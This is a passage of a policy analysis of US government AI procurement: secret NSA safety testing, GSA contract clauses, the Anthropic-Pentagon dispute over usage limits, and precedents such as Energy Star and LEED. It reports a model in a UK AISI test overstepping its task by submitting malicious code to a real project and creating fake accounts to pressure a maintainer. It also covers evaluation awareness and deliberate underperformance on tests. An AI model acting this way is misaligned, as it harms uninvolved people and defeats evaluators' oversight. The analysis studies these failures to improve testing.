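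It is unclear how much testing followed. OpenAI had promised early access within days of the signing. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not name any participating company or say whether one had supplied an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a concern that firms that missed the briefings might stay out because they knew too little about the process. By early September federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

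On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate safety accord, and on 3 December they agreed on its first deadlines. According to Faisal (2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), each company must set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the date. In January the companies are due to write control standards and set up boards to review their compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

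The signatories have not fully defined the "key areas" that these controls must monitor, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) noted, so auditors could be hired before anyone has settled what they should audit. A contract clause could at least make the promises enforceable, because a supplier that falsely certified hiring an auditor would risk a False Claims Act case.

### A contract condition or a law

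In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed requiring safety reviews before federal contracts. Testing would become a minimum requirement for suppliers, but not for other developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

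| Proposal | Reach | Legal force | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's contract condition | Developers that want federal contracts | No review, no contract | Could start through class deviations if the White House agreed |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of advanced AI | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Needs Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced AI | Approval required before release | Needs Congress |
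| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Developers of advanced AI, including models they use only internally | Binding standards, power to block release, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Needs Congress, then 18 months for most measures |

The contract condition would probably take effect sooner than legislation. GSA's AI clause took effect 227 days after its first public draft. At that pace, a testing clause first published in draft on 1 January 2027 would take effect in mid-August. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act that same January, most of it would take effect in July 2028, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. Congress is unlikely to move that quickly. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act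 also has only one Republican backer.

The contract condition has a narrower reach because it covers only the purchased model, and this is a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which the company supplied to customers. A test of the purchased model would have missed Model 2. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test such a model before its developer used it internally. The other two bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

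ARI doesn't treat purchasing as a substitute for legislation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. They argued that voluntary agreements cover only what the companies allow.

### What a test can establish

"Passing" a safety test could mean several things. Evaluators might have measured the model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. They might have checked the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing those capabilities. Or they might have looked for evidence that the model's aims are sound and it won't cause harm on its own initiative.

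Capabilities are the easiest to test. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and count how many it completes. Success is strong evidence that the model can do a task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or more time might have changed the result. Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR (2026) acknowledged that it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone.

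Evaluators normally switch off a model's safeguards for hacking tests, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard practice. The results therefore can't show whether the safeguards work. The NSA's benchmark has the same limit because it measures hacking ability. A model with excellent safeguards could be labelled "covered" while a weaker one with hardly any is not, so an agency would be wrong to read the label as a sign of quality.

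To check safeguards, evaluators try to get around them. If 1,000 independent jailbreak attempts all fail, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.3%. But if users made a million such attempts, a rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 successes. Attackers also invent new methods, which may work better than any the evaluators tried.

A model's aims are the hardest thing to establish, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations, warning that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

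Evaluators can miss bad behaviour if they run a test only a few times. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that is the model's usual rate in this setting, an evaluator who ran the test five times would have had a 31% chance of missing this behaviour.

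In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a questionnaire about its values would have misled a buyer who relied on it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their aims had improved.

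### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

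A certificate based on this review would soon be out of date, because it would depend on a limit that developers are working hard to remove. In its next review, in November, METR looked at the risk that AI would automate research and development. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

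The October reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The internal report included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government that read only the public report would have been too optimistic.

As a condition of sale, a government could require the developer to let outside reviewers see the test logs and publish their findings. Preparing logs for reviewers can itself expose problems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It did not learn that the search had missed some records until it was assembling material for METR, and those records contained a fourth incident.

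### Secret questions and public rules

There are good reasons to keep a test secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would raise the scores without making the models safer. Or they could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the "covered" label. A realistic hacking test might also teach attackers new methods, or reveal what the NSA knows about other countries' capabilities. Tillipman accepts that the prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring rules should stay confidential.

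But the order keeps the whole standard secret, including the threshold. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If an agency gives extra credit to bidders whose models have been through the government's process, a company could lose because officials judged its model too weak to include. The company could challenge the agency's evaluation of its bid, but Tillipman doubts that the challenge would extend to the classified benchmark.

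Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a public benchmark's scoring program counted failed attacks as successes, outside researchers would have a good chance of spotting the error. Under the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because experts outside the process cannot catch errors.

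Tillipman proposes publishing the rules of the test but keeping the questions secret. CAISI would publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, who would run the tests in secure facilities. The NSA would describe classified threats in a confidential annex. Under the published rules, for example, each model might get ten attempts at each of 100 hidden tasks and be covered if it completes 30 of them, and a developer might be able to ask a different assessor to repeat the test. A developer could then dispute a result without seeing the questions, and a contracting officer could explain to bidders what the result means.

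This would suit purchasing much better than the NSA's process, but it would take money and probably legislation, since Tillipman says CAISI lacks the resources and statutory backing. It could also recreate FedRAMP's conflict of interest if developers chose and paid the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists would avoid this by using federally funded research centres, such as one that MITRE runs. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for income, but they depend on the defence agencies that sponsor them and might hesitate to tell a sponsor that its benchmark is faulty.

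### An update one week later

Suppose the developer of the benefits office's chatbot submits a model on 1 March. Evaluators approve it on 31 March, and the developer updates it on 7 April. If the developer kept working on the model during the review, the approval may be slightly out of date even before the update. The White House tried to limit this problem in August by encouraging companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

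How much of the approval survives the update depends on what the developer changed.

| Update | Capability results | Safeguard results | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks a newly found jailbreak | Still valid | Probably better than before | Install now and repeat the safeguard test |
| Retraining to make answers more helpful | Probably still valid | Unreliable | Repeat the safeguard test before installing |
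| New tools, such as a web browser | Out of date | Out of date | Repeat both tests before installing |
| A new model under the same product name | Out of date | Out of date | Start a new review |

A full 30-day review of every update would overwhelm the evaluators. If the developer released an update every week, four or five versions would be under review at any time, and the office would always be using a model at least a month old. If all five companies with CAISI agreements released weekly updates, CAISI would face 260 reviews a year. It had completed little more than 40 in the 21 months to May 2026.

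Someone therefore has to sort the updates, and the developer, which knows most about them, has a reason to call each one minor. The government could run the same automated safeguard test on every update instead of relying on the developer's description. The test would need enough prompts to distinguish a real change from chance. With 200 jailbreak prompts, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 5% means ten successes instead of four, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, the same rise means 50 successes instead of 20, which is almost certainly a real change. A rise of that size could trigger a fuller review as well as a notice.

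Nobody has a similar quick test for a model's aims. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, partly because Anthropic did not publish the report until August. By 7 April the benefits office would have no current evidence about the updated model's aims and could expect none before the next update. It could still limit what the chatbot can do. A chatbot that only drafts letters for staff to check has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change claimants' records or send payments.

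## What AI contracts require, and the dispute over safeguards

A contract can also settle who may limit a chatbot's uses. The benefits office might confine it to drafting letters. The developer might forbid all its customers from using it for certain purposes, or the government might insist that the developer drop those restrictions. The US government sought to have such restrictions dropped twice in early 2026, in a draft of GSA's AI clause and in the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Both episodes test premise 4, that purchasing conditions will favour safety.

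### The GSA clause, sorted by subject

The table compares GSA's March draft with the final text, as Will and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe it.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The government owns its prompts and the model's answers, and the supplier may not train models on them | Adds protection for records that reveal how an agency works |
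| National origin | American AI only, with no foreign components | Terms on foreign control, with exceptions for some open models and components |
| Political neutrality | The model must be "neutral, nonpartisan" and must not favour "ideological dogmas" | "Reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| Safety | Notice of weakened guardrails within seven days, government testing, and suspension until the supplier fixes a problem | Notice of "material" changes within seven days, government testing, and suspension at any time |

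Most of the March draft concerns data protection. It requires suppliers to keep the government's data separate from other customers', limit and log human access to it, and delete it when the contract ends. The final clause also covers what it calls "government usage context". For example, if a tax agency suddenly asked a model thousands of questions about one industry, a record of that traffic could reveal an investigation even if it left out the questions.

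The safety terms mostly require suppliers to inform the government. A supplier may weaken its guardrails as long as it notifies the government, because the clause sets no minimum level of safety. Under the March draft, the notice had to explain the change and its purpose, how the supplier had evaluated it, and any new limitations. The benefits office could act on that information, and the right to suspend use lets it do so at once. The final clause also gives a contractor 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, which could include failing to send a safety notice.

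The government's right to test models covers "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety, so officials could use it to check whether a model helps hackers or gives answers the administration dislikes.

The March draft penalized ideological violations more heavily than safety violations. It made a supplier pay the reasonable cost of removing its system if an agency ended the contract over a breach of the "unbiased AI principles", but not if the supplier had concealed weakened guardrails. The June version capped this liability and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final cap is 25% of the affected order.

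### Open models

The only open models that qualify for the exception to the final clause's foreign-control terms are "fully open" ones, which publish their code and training data as well as their parameters. "Open-weight" models publish only their parameters, so they don't qualify.

This makes some sense as protection against tampering, because experts can search public training data for signs of tampering. But it is a poor guide to safety, because anyone with the parameters of either kind of model can retrain it to remove its guardrails, and a fully open model may have had weak guardrails from the start.

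The clause also limits who owes duties to the government, by requiring contractors to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If the benefits office's supplier sends letters to a developer's servers, the clause covers that developer. It doesn't cover the developer of an open model that the supplier downloads and runs on its own computers, because that developer never sees the data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, saying that duties should fall on whoever handles the data. The approach spares developers that publish a model from duties to customers they have never dealt with, but leaves the supplier to find any weakened guardrails on its own.

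### Refusals and "any lawful Government purpose"

The March draft licensed the government to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose". It added that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

Suppose the benefits office asked its chatbot to rank claimants by how likely they were to commit fraud, based on their social media posts, and that the developer's usage policy forbade this but no law did. Under the draft, the developer could not have enforced its policy by blocking the request with a filter or withdrawing the office's licence. It could have kept any refusals it had trained into the model, since the draft did not require retraining.

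The draft required suppliers to report weakened guardrails within a week, but also to give up restrictions based on their own policies.

GSA retreated from part of this in its June version, which had a narrower licence that PSC welcomed in its August comments. But the final clause still overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it, so the developer's ban on fraud ranking would remain in force only if it didn't conflict with what the clause allows the government to do.

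### The White House policies behind the wording

Much of the clause comes from White House policy. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets rules for how agencies buy AI. It favours American products, warns against dependence on one vendor, and bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI and requires impact assessments for high-impact uses. The March draft cited both memoranda.

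The neutrality terms come from Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order on "woke AI". OMB told agencies how to carry out the order in memorandum M-26-04, issued that December. Under the order's two "unbiased AI principles", a model should be truthful when users want facts and should not favour an ideology. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts for large language models.

The truthfulness principle serves safety, since a benefits office needs accurate answers. The neutrality principle is much harder to apply evenly. The March draft's only example of an ideological dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes, so suppliers could guess which departures from neutrality officials would look for.

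GSA's final text drops most of this language, but the Energy Department's clause is based on it. A supplier accused of falsely certifying compliance with that clause would have an obvious defence, because people honestly disagree about what counts as neutral.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), from June 2026, concerns ending contracts with firms whose conduct conflicts with its AI policies. A supplier might therefore lose a contract even if it delivers exactly what it promised. The First Amendment's protection for contractors' speech limits this power, but Anthropic and the Pentagon have been fighting over the line between a company's conduct and its speech.

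### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

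Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

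Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

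The Pentagon saw the limits as a private company's veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record linked that use to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

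The government's worry about future limits was reasonable, because a military that builds its systems around one model is vulnerable if the supplier changes the terms. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, later told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### The designation and the government-wide ban

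On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring the company essential under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial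 dealings with Anthropic.

GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform that day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. Within a week, Treasury had removed the models and part of the Energy Department had issued stop-work orders. A contractor that was using Claude for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

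### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Within weeks, the California court suspended the measures challenged there, and in August it ruled largely for the company. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company in September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
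|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Supply-chain risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and government-wide ban unlawful | Pentagon's exclusion of Claude upheld |

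Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government had abandoned its main technical claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

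The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to future versions. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new model through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The concern is fair because testing can miss hidden behaviour, but the Pentagon faces the same problem with every supplier. The majority thought Anthropic's refusal set it apart, because the refusal suggested that the company might train Claude to resist uses the Pentagon considered lawful.

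The evidence on motive is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since he threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected a contract term. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, because he wrote that the risk had grown when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Amodei rejected the term in a public statement, so the timing can't show whether the designation was a response to the refusal or to his speaking publicly. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic is easier to judge. Lin found that no law authorised it, and it reached companies whose work with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military.

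The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could affect other developers' safeguards. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. If training a model to decline certain tasks can amount to denying its function, an agency could treat a safeguard as a security risk. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a trade association, also objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling made contractors' position less certain.

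The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, though civilian agencies remain free to choose other suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

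The government has meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using its Mythos model by the spring. Trump signed the September safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should decide what a model may do

The government's best argument for a rule that allows any lawful use is that it leaves defence policy to institutions that answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but the public has no such control over a technology company's executives. If a few developers supplied every capable model and all imposed the same limits, they would in effect be making defence policy.

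But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. An agency might legally buy location records, collect social media posts and search public databases, each as a separate activity. A model could combine the results into a profile of each resident, a use Congress may never have considered. The executive branch also decides first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review that decision for years.

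Elected officials cannot make a model reliable by authorising its use. If a manufacturer warns that a bridge can carry only 20 tonnes, a minister may still order a 40-tonne tank across it, but the warning is still useful. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly such a warning. Its objection to surveillance was more a moral and political judgement, so the argument that elected officials should decide has more force there.

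The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to insist on its terms and buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The argument gives much less support to punishing a supplier that declines those terms. It also doesn't establish whether the Pentagon's decision will make AI safer, because it concerns only who should decide. In this case, the Pentagon used its power as a buyer to try to remove two limits on a model's use.

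### Terms in California, in American cities and in Europe

California's Executive Order N-5-26, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2026, directs state agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. It also requires the state to make its own review of federal supply-chain-risk designations. California therefore counts suppliers' safeguards in their favour, while the Pentagon treated two of Anthropic's limits as grounds for exclusion.

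The GovAI Coalition, the group of state and local governments behind the AI FactSheet, also publishes a template vendor agreement that a small city can attach to a contract instead of drafting its own terms. However, the coalition's experience with FactSheets suggests that many members would struggle to check vendors' answers.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are the most detailed on safety. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The clauses are voluntary, and public buyers who use them fill in the technical details for each purchase. A city buying software to assess benefit claims could require these protections by contract without waiting for the delayed European standards.

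The European clauses mainly protect people affected by a public body's decisions, such as benefit claimants. They wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Whether purchasing power favours safety

Public buyers have their own reasons to want some kinds of safety. An agency is harmed directly if a supplier leaks its data or weakens a model without warning, and GSA kept its terms on both from March through the final text. An agency has less reason to want limits on its own use of the model, because those limits mostly protect other people. Purchasing therefore tends to protect the buyer, and its effect on everyone else depends on who the buyer is.

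Competition among suppliers can make this worse. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. His January memorandum had already made "any lawful use" a minimum requirement, which excludes the suppliers with the firmest restrictions. The requirement took effect as quickly as any safety condition could have. Anthropic kept its two limits although it risked losing billions of dollars, but a company with less commercial revenue might have dropped them.

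Legislation could make contract terms favour safety more consistently. The EU's model clauses favour safety because they follow a law that requires it, and a change of government in one member state wouldn't alter that law. Congress could similarly forbid agencies to demand the removal of specified safeguards, or list the uses of AI that need its approval. Elected officials would still decide what the military may do with a model, but the department buying it would not decide alone. Without such a law, premise 4 holds only while the officials writing the terms want safer models.

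## Whether government purchasing conditions spread to the wider market

Purchasing conditions, good or bad, have much larger effects if they also reach customers outside government. Their reach depends largely on whether suppliers change the product they sell to everyone or build a separate version for the government.

### One product or two

A supplier does better with a single product when

*S* > *A* + *L*

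where, over a year:

- *S* is the cost of maintaining a separate government version, such as extra staff, servers and tests
- *A* is the cost of giving the required feature to all other customers
- *L* is the profit lost because some of those customers dislike the feature (a negative number if they would pay more for it).

The two hypothetical developers from the earlier examples sell $49.5 billion and $12 million a year to commercial customers. Suppose each makes a 40% profit on those sales. One government condition requires notice when guardrails are weakened, which commercial customers don't mind receiving. The other makes the model refuse more requests, which loses each developer 0.5% of its commercial sales.

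| $ million a year | Large: notice | Large: more refusals | Small: notice | Small: more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate version (*S*)** | 60 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature for everyone (*A*) | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lost commercial profit (*L*) | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0.02 |
| **Cost of one product** | 5 | 104 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Decision | One product | Two | One product | One product |

Both companies would send the notices to all their customers, but the large developer would limit the extra refusals to a government version. It would create a separate version for any feature that reduced its commercial sales by more than about 0.3%, while the small developer would do so only if the loss exceeded 29%. Government conditions are therefore least likely to spread through the largest developers, unless their commercial customers barely notice the change.

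### Cheap features with a label

Energy-saving computers fit this pattern. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that entered a low-power "sleep" state when idle. The first version allowed 30 watts in that state, about 70% less than in normal use. Laptops were already starting to save power this way, but desktop manufacturers saw no demand for it. According to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012), one major manufacturer's marketing department told its developers not to bother with it.

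In April 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy Energy Star computers, monitors and printers. His order, *Executive Order 12845* (1993), described the federal government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. It applied to purchases after 18 October, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*. By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified and every major manufacturer was taking part. According to Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, manufacturers feared losing federal sales and expected other buyers to follow the government's lead.

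President Bush tried the same approach in 2001 with standby power, the electricity a device uses when it is switched off but still plugged in. Agencies had to buy products that used one watt or less on standby, or the lowest level available. Harris and colleagues estimated that a low-standby design cost no more than about $1 extra per device. Suppose a company sells a million printers a year, 50,000 of them to the government. Improving the other 950,000 would cost at most about $950,000, which is probably less than running a second production line.

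The government's list of low-standby products grew from 80 at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later, though manufacturers may have been making many of them already. Harris and colleagues predicted that after five years the order would save federal agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and all US consumers nearly 4,000, but two of them worked for the programme that carried out the order. The evidence on Energy Star also lacks a comparison group. Some manufacturers would probably have adopted the label without Clinton's order, but such a sudden rise is hard to explain without it.

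Energy Star also became stricter over time. Its sleep-mode limit eventually fell from 30 watts to two or less, so the standard did not stay at the level manufacturers found easy to meet in 1992.

Tillipman describes a similar pattern with Section 508, the federal rule on buying accessible technology. Other public bodies and large companies began asking vendors for the compliance documents they had prepared for federal agencies. Vendors then found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. But she gives no figures, and disability-discrimination law gave some private buyers their own reasons to ask for accessible products.

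### Car safety and the route through Congress

A purchasing rule can also spread because legislators copy it. *Public Law 88-515*, enacted in August 1964, barred the federal government from buying cars without the safety devices that GSA specified. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and manufacturers then had a year and 90 days to comply. GSA issued 17 standards in June 1965, for 1967-model cars.

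The U.S. Congress went on to regulate all new cars in 1966 and told regulators to base the first standards, due by 31 January 1967, on existing ones. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traces 16 of the first 22 passenger-car standards wholly or partly to GSA standards.

Those standards required little invention. All production cars already had the required windscreen wipers and door latches. General Motors was fitting all its cars with steering columns that absorbed the energy of a crash, after more than eight years of research by the industry.

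In 1976 GAO examined accident records from North Carolina and New York and found 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in accidents involving 1966 to 1968 models than in those involving older cars. But GSA's standards first applied to the 1967 models, and about 30 states had passed seat-belt laws by the 1966 model year. Carmakers had been considering belts for every new car even before Congress passed the purchasing law, according to Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1963).

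The political pressure for general regulation came mostly from elsewhere. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) emphasises Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the scandal after General Motors admitted investigating him. Carmakers believed that safety did not sell, partly because a 1956 Ford marketed on safety had done badly. In their view *L* was high, so federal purchases alone might not have changed the cars everyone else bought. The purchasing rule's clearest contribution was a set of written standards that regulators could adopt quickly.

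GSA seems to have lost its lead once the general standards existed. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), the National Transportation Safety Board urged GSA to "again" set advanced standards for the cars it bought. GSA's $1,500 price limit was a further obstacle. In 1968 GSA reported a lack of bids for cars under the limit, which Automotive Fleet complained was ten years old and predated the new safety features.

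### Green buildings and the people who design them

The best statistical evidence comes from Californian cities that set environmental standards for their own new buildings but did not impose them on private developers. Most of these cities chose LEED, a rating scheme run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. LEED awards points for design features and environmental performance, and the owner of a certified building gets a plaque to display.

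*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. It compared 26 cities that had adopted a green procurement rule with 180 that had not, matching them by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of environmental attitudes. Private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED certification, which the paper describes as a 30% increase.

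Cities that already favoured green building might have adopted these rules and also given green projects easier permits. Simcoe and Toffel therefore looked at 80 neighbouring cities without such a rule. Private registrations there were still 12% higher than in similar cities elsewhere.

The results are less certain when the analysis follows the same cities before and after a rule. The effect in adopting cities remains positive but could be due to chance, while the effect in neighbouring cities is statistically significant.

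Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and contractors who understood LEED, while those professionals were waiting for enough work to justify the training. The rules guaranteed some of that work. The yearly number of professionals gaining LEED accreditation rose by about 22% in adopting cities, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. More professionals led to more private LEED projects, which in turn led more professionals to gain accreditation. The rules did not seem to work mainly by making people aware of LEED, since their effect was no larger in greener cities.

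Every building is a separate product, so the choice between one product and two hardly arises here. The cities' rules spread through people's skills, since an architect who learned LEED for a town hall could use it on an office block. AI testing might spread the same way if a firm that learned to test chatbots for federal agencies sold the same service to banks.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys only a small share, and AI is such a market. Government at all levels accounts for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, far more than the federal share of leading AI developers' revenue. LEED buildings also tend to command rents 3% to 5% higher, which gave private property developers their own reason to seek certification.

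The study counted LEED registrations and did not measure whether the buildings saved energy. Simcoe and Toffel also point out that a sharp pass mark can encourage suppliers to do just enough to pass. If the government required 100 jailbreak tests, a developer that used to run 1,000 might decide that 100 was enough.

### The network protocols that agencies bought and didn't use

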